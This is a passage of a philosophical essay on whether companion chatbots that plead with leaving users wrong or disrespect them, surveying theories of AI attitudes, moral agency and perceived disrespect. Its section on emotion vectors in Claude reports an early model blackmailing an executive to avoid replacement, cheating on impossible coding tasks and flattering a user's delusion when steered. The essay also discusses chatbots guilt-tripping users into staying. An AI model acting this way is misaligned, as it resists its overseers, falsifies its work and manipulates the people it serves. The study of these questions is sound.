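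Invented names are harder to explain. Suppose a companion chatbot makes up a card game called "Thornwick" and later asks the user if she'd like to play Thornwick again. Nobody in the training data used that word for that game, so the word can't have inherited its reference from the training data. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the case would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, because it could then have introduced the name intending to refer to the game. Interpretationists can accept this explanation without supposing that the model is conscious. A bibliotechnist might answer that the user gives the name its reference when she starts using it. Even if that answer fails, intending to name a card game is very different from wanting the user's company.

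Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only because of what the speaker intends. Suppose Sita believes that a flying mammal is caught in the window and says that a bat is stuck there, when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention must have fixed which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to all language, because any string of sounds could have meant anything, and only a speaker's intention settles which community's conventions she is following. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada. They say that language models lack the necessary intentions, partly because models trained only on text have no information about the things that words refer to.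 They conclude that chatbot outputs literally mean nothing, however useful they are.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the companion chatbot hasn't told the user that it will be lonely, so it hasn't lied to her. But their argument can't establish that chatbots lack attitudes, because it assumes that they lack the relevant ones. Goldstein and Levinstein dispute the claim that training on text leaves a model unconnected to the things the text describes. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model, so a causal chain links cats to the model's activations. Many models now also take in images. These replies work better for cats than for loneliness, since no picture could show a chatbot what its own loneliness would be.

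Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but denies that people who talk to chatbots must be confused. Mallory draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which real objects serve as props that determine what the players should imagine. An actor playing Brutus can stab Caesar with a banana, whatever the farmer who grew it intended it for. Similarly, a chatbot's words can make it true in a game of make-believe that someone is talking to you, even if nobody meant anything by them. People can also learn about the real world through the game, just as they can find an Italian town by imagining that the country is a boot.

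Mallory's main case is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory points out that she had watched him work on it for months. It would be irrational for her both to believe and not to believe that the program was intelligent, but she could rationally imagine that it was while believing that it wasn't.

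In the make-believe of the goodbye case, the companion both wants the user to stay and adores her. Fictionalism is unusual in attributing regard to chatbots as readily as desire, but neither exists outside the story. The story can still have real effects, as sad films do, and Mallory allows that some users really are deluded. Mallory limits the theory to the chatbots of the time and says that later systems might have intentions.

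A fictionalist and an interpretationist could agree about everything a companion chatbot does and still disagree about whether it wants the user to stay. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) offers terms that set this disagreement aside. Roughly, a system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whether or not the desire is real. He argues that we talk to quasi-agents, each a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. A companion that keeps a long record of its conversations with one user could then be a single quasi-agent throughout, with a quasi-desire for her to stay. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this avoids the interesting question, because it describes the mechanics of the interaction without giving an account of experience. The vocabulary is still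 useful for the argument about wronging, since it lets us describe the chatbot accurately before deciding whether attitudes that exist only under interpretation count morally.

### Emotion-like states in Claude

These theories don't describe what happens inside a chatbot when it answers someone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for states resembling emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a pattern of activation, or vector, for that emotion.

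The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote cheerfully about taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still said they felt great. So the model represents something about the user's situation that the user hasn't noticed. This matters for Marshall's charge of insensitivity, which seemed to require a persuader that could have taken notice of the other person's aims.

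The model also represents the user's emotions separately from those that suit its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the two should differ, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They compared the vector readings at the end of the user's message with those just before the reply and found almost no correlation (0.11). The readings just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's emotional content (0.87). In all eight cases, the reading for the "loving" vector rose between the two points.

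To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened them while the model was running, a technique called steering. In one scenario, the model acted as a company's email assistant and discovered that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. In another experiment, on programming tasks with impossible requirements, steering from low to high desperation raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one transcript, the model steered towards desperation cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its text. Whether a chatbot's goodbye sounds cheerful or lonely may therefore not show whether a state resembling desperation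 produced it.

The experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people too readily, bears most closely on whether chatbots have regard for their users. A user said that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now afraid to paint disasters. Normally the model politely suggested that the user was remembering the paintings that seemed to come true and forgetting the rest. Strengthening the "loving" vector made it call the paintings a gift, while weakening the vector made it reject the belief more bluntly.

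This evidence doesn't show that Claude loves its users, or even that it is fond of them. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as representing *concepts* of emotions, and say that the findings don't imply any subjective experience. The vectors came from stories about invented characters, and a novelist can use the concept of love to write a love letter without loving anyone. The "loving" vector also rose in the eight-message test whatever the user had written, so it may reflect a general habit of replying warmly rather than a response to anyone in particular.

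Respect and contempt also tend to last. Someone who respects you still does while you are talking about the weather. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. A probe they trained to detect a character's lasting emotional state did well on test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The probe's failure doesn't prove that nothing persists, because the model may recover a character's emotion from the earlier conversation when that emotion is relevant. They also found that the model represents the other speaker's emotions in much the same way whether that speaker is a user or "Person 2" in an invented dialogue.

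Even a detailed picture of the user's feelings wouldn't amount to regard for her, since con artists also pay close attention to what their victims feel. And if the "loving" vector corresponds to something like affection, the painting example suggests that it isn't recognition respect, because someone who gave proper weight to the painter's ability to reason would have kept offering reasons.

### Wanting her to stay without regard for her

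Three shopkeepers might all want a customer to keep browsing. The first respects her and would gladly let her go if she said she was late. The second thinks she is a fool with money to spend. The third has never thought about her except as a sale. All three might use the same words to keep her in the shop. So even if we were certain that the companion chatbot wants the user to stay, we wouldn't know whether it has any regard for her.

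Interpretationists could try to settle this by looking at more of the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the user says that she has an early shift tomorrow, or that she has thought about it and really wants to go. If the chatbot then wishes her good night, it seems to take her reasons into account. If it pleads just as hard, a desire for her to stay is enough to explain this. Interpretationists should add that it looks down on her only if that helps to predict something else, such as mocking replies or a habit of dismissing her opinions but not other people's. Representationalists would look for a state that represents her as entitled to decide and that affects the replies. The emotion vectors don't show that Claude has such a state, and Claude isn't one of the companion apps that produced the manipulative goodbyes.

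One might object that disrespect doesn't require an attitude as complex as contempt. The third shopkeeper disrespects his customer if he notices that she wants to leave, could take that into account, and carries on regardless. On this view, a chatbot might also disrespect a user, without any further feeling about her, if it believes she has decided to go, wants her to stay, and could give her decision some weight but doesn't. The ability to weigh her decision is the hardest of these conditions to establish. The fact that a chatbot would have let her go if its developers had trained it differently doesn't make it able to weigh her decision now. It would help to know whether the chatbot, without retraining, ever stops pleading because of the reasons users give.

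If disregard also requires the feelings that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes in respect, beliefs and desires won't be enough for it. That would help anyone who argues that the chatbot doesn't wrong the user. Interpretationists now have fairly good evidence that strong models have beliefs, so they can't easily deny that these models have any propositional attitudes. Denying only that the models have regard is much safer. But someone who defends the argument this way would need to explain why the third shopkeeper seems to disrespect his customer even though he has hardly thought about her.

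## Would attitudes that exist only under interpretation count morally?

Suppose that for months a companion chatbot has pleaded with a user to stay, whatever reason she gave for leaving. It mocks her plans and explains simple things to her twice, but it does neither when her sister borrows the phone. If the best way to predict its replies is to suppose that it looks down on her, interpretationists would have to accept that it has contempt for her.

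Many people would still deny that this contempt could wrong her, because they think an attitude that exists only under interpretation cannot make an act disrespectful. We can call this the moral emptiness claim. If this claim is true, the argument that the chatbot does not wrong its user still works even if chatbots have attitudes in the interpretationist's sense. But "only under interpretation" could mean either that the attitude exists only because somebody chooses to describe the chatbot that way, or that having the attitude is just a matter of behaving in a way that fits the description.

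### When interpreters disagree

One argument for the emptiness claim is that two interpretations can be equally good. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagines Brown and Jones, who each use their own interpretation of a woman called Ella to predict what she will do. Both do well overall, but they disagree about some important cases, and each treats his own failures as noise. Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thinks they can differ more deeply, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. There may still be no fact that settles which of them has described Ella's real beliefs, and then the choice is up to the observer.

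Suppose Brown and Jones study a companion chatbot that mocks its user. Brown thinks it has contempt for her, while Jones thinks it is fond of her and is teasing her clumsily. If both interpretations predict its replies equally well, whether it wronged her seems to depend on which one we prefer, when it ought to depend on what the chatbot did.

However, Dennett doesn't think interpreters invent what they find. He illustrates this with printed frames of 900 dots, in which a program has drawn five black bars and then added random specks. To send someone an exact copy of a frame, you could list every dot, but it is usually shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If ascribing beliefs and desires lets us predict behaviour without tracking all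 the physical details, they are real in a similar way, even if nobody looks for them.

So Jones can't make the contempt disappear by preferring another description. This only partly answers the argument, because Jones's pattern may be just as real as Brown's. How often such ties occur also matters. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls them practically negligible for human beings, because complex systems allow fewer interpretations. A thermostat is easy to reinterpret, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it a way to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, far fewer interpretations would fit.

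A companion chatbot is much more complex than a thermostat, but it can do far less than a person. Two interpretations of it are also more likely to fit equally well when they differ over how it regards the user than when they differ over what it wants. Brown and Jones agree that the chatbot wants the user to stay, because this explains much of what it does. Attributing contempt to it explains less of its behavior, so there is less evidence to decide between their interpretations on that point.

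If rival interpretations are equally good, we could say that it is indeterminate whether the chatbot wronged the user. She would then have a definite complaint only if all of them ascribe contempt to the chatbot. We may have to accept something similar about people. Dennett thinks that when someone deceives himself, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. If a man deceives himself about why he interrupts his wife, it might be indeterminate whether he looks down on her, but nobody concludes that contempt between spouses never matters. Rival interpretations therefore excuse the chatbot only when they are equally good, and in the case of the two sisters, no other interpretation is as good.

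### Thermostats and pantomime villains

Another argument is that systems acquire interpreted attitudes too easily for those attitudes to matter morally. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is warm enough. An electrician once taught him to protect a water pump by thinking of lightning as wanting the best way to the ground, and giving it a more obvious path than the pump. But a thermostat that lets your room get cold hasn't slighted you, even if it has beliefs and acts on them.

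Dennett does require, at a minimum, that ascribing attitudes give us predictive power we didn't already have. Saying that the lectern in his lecture hall wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, and believes that it is already there, fails this test because it only predicts that the lectern won't move, which we already knew. A thermostat can pass, at least for people who don't know how it works, although Dennett admits that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler.

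Contempt requires much more than the beliefs we might attribute to a thermostat. To look down on someone, a system needs some conception of her as a person whose opinions and decisions might count. Supposing that a thermostat had this conception wouldn't help us predict anything it does. A thermostat's interpreted attitudes have no moral weight, but it doesn't follow that contempt would have none in a system complex enough to have it.

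Fiction is a harder comparison, because authors can give their characters any attitude. A pantomime villain may sneer at the audience, and everyone will interpret him correctly, but he wrongs nobody. Mallory applies to chatbots a theory of make-believe on which fictional truth is not a kind of truth, just as a fake Breughel is not a kind of Breughel.

Fiction also limits what interpreters can correctly say, so such limits don't show that an interpretation is factual. Mallory points out that the real Baker Street settles some things about Sherlock Holmes, such as that he lived near Regent's Park, even if Conan Doyle never wrote them down. Two users could likewise agree on how haughty a companion's character is and correct anyone who got it wrong. An interpretation's popularity is even weaker evidence that it is factual. Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology, only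 by selling it, and companion apps also make money by selling a character.

A better test is whether the interpretation still predicts behaviour when the story stops. An actor playing a villain will stop sneering and call for help if someone in the front row collapses. Suppose a user steps out of a game with her companion chatbot and says she has to go because her child is ill. If the chatbot drops its haughty manner and tells her to ring a doctor, the contempt was part of the story. If it belittles the illness and keeps pleading, the story is a worse explanation of its behaviour, although a single reply like this might only show that it failed to notice the game was over.

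### Does anyone really hold the attitude?

The emptiness claim probably appeals to people mostly because they want real attitudes from each other. If you learn that a friend's admiration was an act, you lose something you cared about, even if he always behaved admiringly towards you. Contempt also seems to matter because someone really has it. One might say that a chatbot can produce a pattern of contemptuous replies without anyone holding the contempt.

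Interpretationists can reply that human attitudes are interpreted too. Dennett applies his account of belief to people as well as to chess computers. If we extend it to contempt, a person's contempt is also a pattern in their behavior, and it still counts morally. So existing under interpretation isn't enough to make an attitude morally empty.

The parity reply still allows for a difference between real and feigned admiration. A false friend behaves differently when you are out of the room, or once he gets what he wanted, so the best interpretation of everything he does won't include admiration.

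A complete physical explanation does not make an attitude unreal. Dennett develops an example from Robert Nozick, in which brilliant Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict every movement of his fingers from physics, without supposing that he wants anything. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and the Martians miss this if they see only moving particles. If he despised his clients, it would be odd to tell them that his contempt was empty because the Martians could predict his behavior without referring to it.

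Dennett makes a related point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who realised this could predict what it would do next by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells. So even if a chatbot only predicts the next word, that does not show that it lacks attitudes.

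The parity reply won't persuade people who reject interpretationism about humans. Representationalists, for example, would say that the stockbroker's contempt is an inner state. But if they say that the chatbot has no such state, they are denying that it has contempt at all. People who make the emptiness claim accept that the chatbot has contempt in some sense but deny that this matters.

Even if human contempt and a chatbot's contempt consist in the same sort of pattern, they may differ morally. Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* draws on Strawson and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to argue that humans and robots would differ morally even if robots behaved as well as humans or better. A real pattern also isn't sufficient for disrespect, so there has to be some further condition. Dennett says his strategy works on most mammals. A fox wants the farmer's hens and takes no account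 of his claim to them, but it doesn't disrespect him.

### Companies and states

Companies and states seem able to disrespect people without being conscious, which is a reason to doubt that consciousness is the further condition. A bank might make widows phone five times to close their husbands' accounts, because each call is another chance to sell them something. Even if the clerks are all kind and the managers who set the policy looked only at a sales chart, the widows could reasonably say that the bank treats them with contempt. A state that makes one ethnic group carry passes may go on disrespecting that group's members after the officials who devised the scheme have died.

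In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) notes that theories of group agency often treat corporations as moral agents without supposing that they are conscious. But a corporation has conscious members, and Semler accepts that someone could consider them essential to its moral agency. The bank's clerks can notice that the widows are upset, and its managers can change the policy. A chatbot has no members, and if we counted the staff of the company that runs it, the disrespect would seem to belong to the company.

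The comparison suggests that something can disrespect people without being conscious itself, but it doesn't show that disrespect can occur with no consciousness anywhere behind it. Someone could also read "the bank despises us" as shorthand for a complaint about the managers, and then the comparison wouldn't support even the first claim.

### Does contempt require feeling?

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that moral agents must be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person, giving to charity or insulting people, but feels nothing. Véliz argues that such a creature couldn't be a moral agent, and that the same is true of algorithms.

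Véliz argues that moral agents act for moral reasons, that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to them, and that nothing matters to a being that can't feel. If you ask a moral zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, it may step back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave, since it has never felt pain. A machine could store a list of values with a number for the importance of each, but it wouldn't value anything, so it couldn't act from good or ill will. On this view, a companion chatbot might assign a high or low number to a user's need for sleep, but it couldn't care about her or hold her in contempt.

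Part of this case is weaker than it was in 2021, when Véliz wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it one way or another. Chatbots now often change their answers when a user gives them a reason. Véliz could still say that what the user says is only an input to the chatbot and not a reason for it. But this defence rests on the chatbot's lack of feeling, because its behaviour no longer supports the point as clearly.

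Semler denies that moral understanding requires feeling. We can think about other people's pain without feeling it ourselves. A being that knew everything about pain except how it feels would still know that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad. We also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, which people can then extend to cases they haven't experienced, such as childbirth. Semler doubts that we understand others this way, since someone who has occasionally been sad can't work out from that what depression is like. But the people in these examples have all felt something. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that a being could have it is partly speculative.

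Pain may also be the wrong example for disrespect. In the goodbye case the user suffers no harm. To disrespect her, the chatbot would have to grasp that it is up to her whether to leave, and it isn't clear why grasping this would require experiencing pain. Semler suggests that concepts such as democracy and equality don't depend on feeling, and the concept of a right to decide seems similar. A sentience requirement is more plausible for cruelty than for disrespect.

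Followers of Strawson might have a better reason to require feeling. They could say that contempt is partly a feeling, or that only beings with emotions can take part in the relationships in which regard matters. Semler accepts that the argument won't convince people whose theories of responsibility centre on emotions, and counts Strawson's theory among these. This concession matters because the idea that we owe each other good will came from Strawson. But if his followers require feeling, they would have to explain how the bank can show contempt for the widows.

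A sentience requirement would also be hard to apply. In *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's paper, Barrow (2022) objects that nobody can confirm sentience from outside. Véliz answers this kind of worry by arguing that we can't prove rocks aren't sentient either, so the burden of proof is on those who think algorithms are. Barrow finds the comparison weak because algorithms, unlike rocks, affect the world independently of their designers. That difference could make a mistake about algorithms more serious, but it doesn't make them more likely to feel things.

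Véliz also worries that treating algorithms as moral agents would let their makers escape responsibility. That is a reason to be careful about whom we blame, but not evidence that a chatbot can't show contempt.

### Understanding and answering for what one does

The further condition must require more than sentience, since the fox is sentient. A baby who spills juice on your rug is also sentient, but Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) say in *Emotional Alignment* that frustration with the baby may be appropriate and resentment isn't, because a baby can't yet reason ethically about the consequences of its behaviour. Véliz regards sentience as necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. Perhaps, then, contempt counts morally only in something that understands morality.

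Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding. On this account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the reasons against the act that it is wrong, or give those reasons if she already knows it is wrong, and she can do the same in similar cases. Chatbots can produce text that seems to meet much of this standard. They can probably explain, for example, why it is wrong to guilt-trip a friend into staying at a party, and apply the explanation to a chatbot that claims to be lonely.

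But Semler also requires moral agents to change what they do in response to moral reasons. Suppose a chatbot explains what is wrong with guilt-tripping and then pleads with the next user who tries to leave. It might resemble a hypocrite who knows better, or a student who has only learned to write good ethics essays. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about psychopaths. Véliz thinks they can report what other people consider wrong but have no moral convictions, so they aren't full moral agents. Semler suggests they may just be bad moral agents. The comparison with a hypocrite would be more convincing if the reasons the chatbot gave sometimes led it to let people go.

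Interpretationists can accept this condition, because we can also ascribe moral understanding from what a system says and does. The emptiness claim would then not hold for every system, since interpreted contempt would count in any system that we also had to interpret as understanding morality. A sentience requirement would support the emptiness claim better. If two systems could behave identically although only one felt anything, we couldn't tell whose contempt counted by interpreting their behaviour.

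One could also require that a system be able to answer for itself. Véliz adopts the philosopher Gary Watson's idea that accountable beings are answerable to others for how they live. They can recognise other people's moral claims, and are liable to blame or punishment if they ignore them. Véliz thinks that locking a robot in a cell would be mere show, because the robot doesn't value freedom. Semler imagines a zombie that comes closer to answering for itself, since after harming someone it can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation.

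A companion chatbot's apology to a user who complains isn't worth much if the chatbot would apologise just as readily for something it never did, and pleads with her again the next evening. To answer for what it did, the chatbot would have to connect the apology with its own earlier conduct and behave differently afterwards. A bank can do this because it keeps records and can change its policies. A chatbot with a long memory of its conversations with one user might be able to do part of this.

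The ability to answer for an act may not be a separate condition for disrespect. A man who insults you and dies that night never answers for it, but he still insulted you. His ability to answer at the time seems to be what matters, and that ability may amount to little more than his having understood what he was doing.

### Antill on love for AI

In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) rejects the common assumption that an AI must be conscious to have moral status. Antill argues that a functionally sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love, and therefore of moral concern, without being conscious. The paper focuses mainly on possible future systems but also draws consequences for debates about current generative AI.

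One of the main reasons for a sentience requirement is the natural thought that interpersonal attitudes make sense only if the other party has experiences. Love seems to need this at least as much as resentment does. So if we could appropriately love an AI that wasn't conscious, that reason would be weaker, and it would be hard to dismiss the AI's contempt just because it felt nothing.

However, love for an AI is our attitude, while contempt for a user would be the AI's. People appropriately love babies, who can't hold anyone in contempt. Antill's conclusion therefore supports the idea that users could wrong an AI more directly than the idea that an AI could wrong users. The second idea also requires that the AI understand what it owes people and be able to act on it. A sufficiently sophisticated AI might meet that condition too, but being lovable wouldn't guarantee it.

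### Pretend contempt and real patterns

Suppose a user asks her companion to play a countess who despises commoners, and it tells her to be grateful for a minute of its time. The emptiness claim is clearly right about this contempt, which exists only in a game. It would also be right if she forgot she was playing. Mallory quotes an example from Kendall Walton, in which cracks in a rock happen to spell the beginning of a story about three bears. If they spelled an insult, a passing walker might be upset, but the rock wouldn't have shown her any contempt. If fictionalists are right about current chatbots, a companion that says scornful things to its users doesn't show them any contempt either.

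The chatbot that mocks one sister and not the other is a harder case, as long as the difference persists and nobody asked for it. Ascribing contempt to the chatbot helps us predict its replies, and would do so even if the user had never thought of them as contemptuous. Someone who says this contempt is empty has to show that the chatbot lacks something else that disrespect requires, such as feeling or moral understanding. It isn't enough to point out that we could describe the chatbot differently, or that we can ascribe beliefs to thermostats too. They may be able to show that something is missing, but better evidence about the chatbot could undermine their argument.

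The companion apps that De Freitas and his co-authors studied are a less clear case, since it is uncertain whether those chatbots steadily wanted users to stay, let alone looked down on them. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that it is indeterminate how our concepts apply to them. If so, there may be no answer to whether a chatbot's lonely goodbye shows disregard for the user.

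## Is a user wronged when a system seems to disrespect them?

If it is unclear whether a chatbot has any regard for its users, it may be better to look at how its behaviour comes across to them. Someone who takes this approach can accept that chatbots have no attitudes but deny that showing disrespect requires one. This position is easier to hold than it sounds because "show" has two senses. A thermometer shows that a child has a fever only if she has one, but an actor can show grief without grieving. Showing disrespect requires an attitude in the first sense, but in the second a display may be enough.

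Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues rely on something like the actor's sense in *Respectful Things* (2018), a paper about smart home devices. They distinguish having respect for someone from doing the things that normally indicate it, and argue that a device could behave respectfully without having any respect. They add that devices can be intrusive or obtuse, and that owners throw out the ones that are. But they remark that an alarm clock can disappoint us without betraying us, because we only rely on it and don't trust it as we would a person. An owner could likewise have good reason to throw out an intrusive speaker without having a complaint against it.

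A *perception account* is any view on which a system's act can be disrespectful because of how the user takes it, or would reasonably take it. It comes in three versions:

- **The feeling account.** An act is disrespectful if the user feels disrespected by it.
- **The reasonable-user account.** An act is disrespectful if a reasonable user in her position would take it that way.
- **The public-meaning account.** An act is disrespectful if it has a disrespectful meaning in the surrounding culture, whatever lies behind it.

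A word's public meaning, how a reasonable user would take it, and how the actual user feels can all differ. Suppose a user tells her chatbot that her father used to mock her by calling her "Professor", and the next day the chatbot calls her "Professor". The word's public meaning is flattering, but a reasonable user who had told that story would probably take it as a jibe. If the actual user is distracted and doesn't notice the word, she won't feel anything.

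### Feeling slighted

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery come closest to the feeling account. They hold that how a user feels treated by a system has moral weight of its own, whatever the system is able to intend. Their argument draws on research that found people apply social norms to computers, even those with hardly any human features. In one early study, people rated a computer's performance more highly in its presence, much as they might be kinder about a colleague who was in the room. In later research, people described self-checkout machines shaming them in public for scanning items wrongly. They knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant offence, but they still said the machine treated them rudely.

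So people can feel disrespected without believing that anyone disrespects them. This doesn't show that the feeling is correct, since people also duck when something in a 3D film seems to fly at them, even though they know nothing will hit them.

The feeling account has particular trouble with oversensitive users. If a man insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and feels belittled when a chatbot politely tells him that it's Canberra, then on the feeling account the chatbot has disrespected him. Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, mentions a more serious case, which she takes from Rachel Bayefsky. White people in the American South complained that having to associate with black people as equals humiliated them. They may well have felt humiliated, but nobody wronged them by treating black people as their equals.

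The account also mistakenly implies that users who never notice anything are not wronged. It would be odd if someone who read your diary could avoid wronging you simply by making sure you never found out.

Alberts and colleagues could reply that they want to help designers, not define disrespect. They translate respect into duties to affirm a user's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. They base these duties on psychological research into what people need to do well, because they think claims about human dignity are contentious, whereas researchers can measure the benefits of respectful treatment. Those benefits are a good reason to build considerate chatbots. However, they use "harm" for any adverse effect on a person, including a bad experience, so feeling slighted counts as a harm. If disrespect matters because of such effects, a user who feels fine seems to have no complaint,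 and we would still have no explanation of how harmless influence could wrong someone.

Marshall remarks that even apparent disrespect will produce resistance, to explain why people who judge persuasion only by its results should care about respect. A canvasser whose sincere question sounds like a sneer may lose a vote just as surely as one who really sneers. But the voter's likely reaction doesn't show that the sincere canvasser has wronged anyone. Likewise, a user who logs off in anger at a chatbot's tone may have no legitimate complaint against it.

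### What would a reasonable user think?

On the reasonable-user account, the chatbot didn't disrespect the man who got the capital of Australia wrong, since a reasonable user wouldn't mind a polite correction. The account also allows for a chatbot to disrespect someone who doesn't notice, provided that a reasonable user who did notice would take offence.

But reasonable people make mistakes about disrespect. Suppose you wave to a friend across the street and he looks straight at you and walks on. You could reasonably conclude that he has snubbed you. Later you find out that he had lost his contact lenses and couldn't see you. You would then say that you had nothing to forgive, because he never snubbed you, even though his behaviour was good evidence that he had.

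*Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* describes a similar case. When someone from another culture makes an insulting remark, the listener may wonder whether it is a cultural mishap, or may attribute it to the speaker and take it as a slight. A reasonable listener who decided it was a mishap would no longer consider it a slight, although the words would sound just as bad.

So we have to decide how much the reasonable user knows about the chatbot. If she knows everything relevant, including whether it has any regard for her, her reaction will depend on that knowledge, and the account gives the right answer only because she already knows it. If she knows only how the reply looks, she may be in the same position you were in when your friend walked past.

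Someone could defend the account by comparing disrespect with humour. A joke can be funny because people with a good sense of humour would laugh at it, whatever the comedian was thinking. Perhaps a remark is disrespectful if sensible people would feel slighted by it. But people don't usually stop finding a joke funny when they learn what the comedian had in mind, whereas learning about the contact lenses normally removes the slight.

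The users who objected to self-checkout machines are a harder case, because they felt slighted even though they knew that nobody may have meant to slight them. One explanation is that their feelings didn't match their beliefs, as when someone feels nervous on a glass floor she knows is safe. Another is that they were right to feel slighted, because people owe it to each other not to seem contemptuous, as well as not to be contemptuous. If your short-sighted friend knows that he often walks past people without noticing them, he ought to warn them, and you could fairly complain if he didn't.

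This seems to me the most promising defense of the reasonable-user account, but your friend neglects a duty to take care over how he comes across, and only someone who can take care has that duty. The people who decide how a chatbot talks can take such care, but whether the chatbot can depends on the abilities that were in dispute before we turned to appearances.

### Hellman on demeaning acts

Hellman, a law professor, asks what made racial segregation wrong. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman had argued that it humiliated people, and he defined humiliation as something that happens only if the victim goes along with the insult. Hellman objects that segregation didn't humiliate Rosa Parks when she refused to move to the back of a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, but Parks still had a complaint. Hellman says the same of Nelson Mandela, whose jailers on Robben Island made black prisoners wear short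 trousers, like boys, while other prisoners wore long ones.

On Hellman's view, segregation *demeaned* black people. To demean someone is to express, from a position of power over her, that she is less worthy of concern or respect than other people. What an act expresses depends on the best interpretation of it in its culture, not on what any particular person takes it to mean. For example, making black passengers sit at the back of the bus expressed contempt in Montgomery. A school bus rule that put teenagers at the back would not, because society doesn't shut teenagers out in the same way, and they like sitting there. Most people feel demeaned when someone powerful demeans them, but Hellman says that this feeling is "not relevant" to whether they were demeaned.

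Hellman explains the role of power by comparing demeaning someone with giving an order. A boss who tells an employee to stay late has given an order even if the employee goes home. An employee who says the same thing to the boss has only made a rude request. So an act can demean someone even if they defy it, as long as the actor has enough power.

A tutoring chatbot that tells a girl that people like her needn't bother with physics, for example, sends the right kind of message. Hellman judges power by what one party can do to the other, such as firing, jailing or mocking them. A tutor that marks the girl's homework, and that her school makes her use, seems to have some power over her. A companion app that she could delete seems to have less, unless she has come to depend on it for company.

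It is less clear that the chatbot is doing the demeaning. In Hellman's examples, the actor is a person or an organisation, such as a hotel owner or the city of Montgomery. She doesn't suggest that the bus, or a sign on it, demeaned Parks. If the chatbot is more like the sign, the girl's complaint is against the school or the company.

Only an actor can demean someone, as insults that arise by chance show. If cracks in a rock happened to spell an insult, its public meaning would be clear, but the rock wouldn't have demeaned anyone. A defender of the public-meaning account could reply that a chatbot's output isn't random and responds to what the user has written. But a cliff reliably echoes an insult shouted at it without insulting the person who shouted.

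### Objections from the literature on discrimination

Hellman raises two difficulties for her own account. First, it may demand too much, because a law can disparage people without expressing that they have less moral worth. Supporters of California's ban on same-sex marriage, for instance, claimed that the ban expressed a view about unions and not about the people in them. Second, some acts hardly express anything. An employer who turns down a disabled applicant because adapting the workplace would cost too much may not be sending any message.

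Hellman responds that people can also express disrespect by failing to give enough consideration to someone's interests. A child who leaves dirty dishes all over the kitchen shows disrespect for the parent who has to cook there, though no convention makes dirty dishes a symbol of contempt. She doesn't think this kind of everyday thoughtlessness demeans anyone, but a similar failure might when someone's job or right to marry is at stake.

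This idea would fit chatbots better than the idea of a symbolic insult, because a companion chatbot's plea can ignore a user's interests while sounding fond of her. But the idea no longer depends on appearances. The child could have thought about the parent and didn't, so we would have to ask whether the chatbot could have thought about the user.

Thomsen (2023), in *No Disrespect*, is much less sympathetic to Hellman's expressive account and considers the arguments against it overwhelmingly strong. The paper only cites those arguments, and concentrates on a rival account that locates disrespect in how the discriminator thinks and decides. Some versions of that account require an offending mental state, such as a belief that the other person matters less. Others require only that the discriminator fail to recognise the person's moral status. Thomsen finds the latter more plausible because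 they also cover people who disregard someone without despising them.

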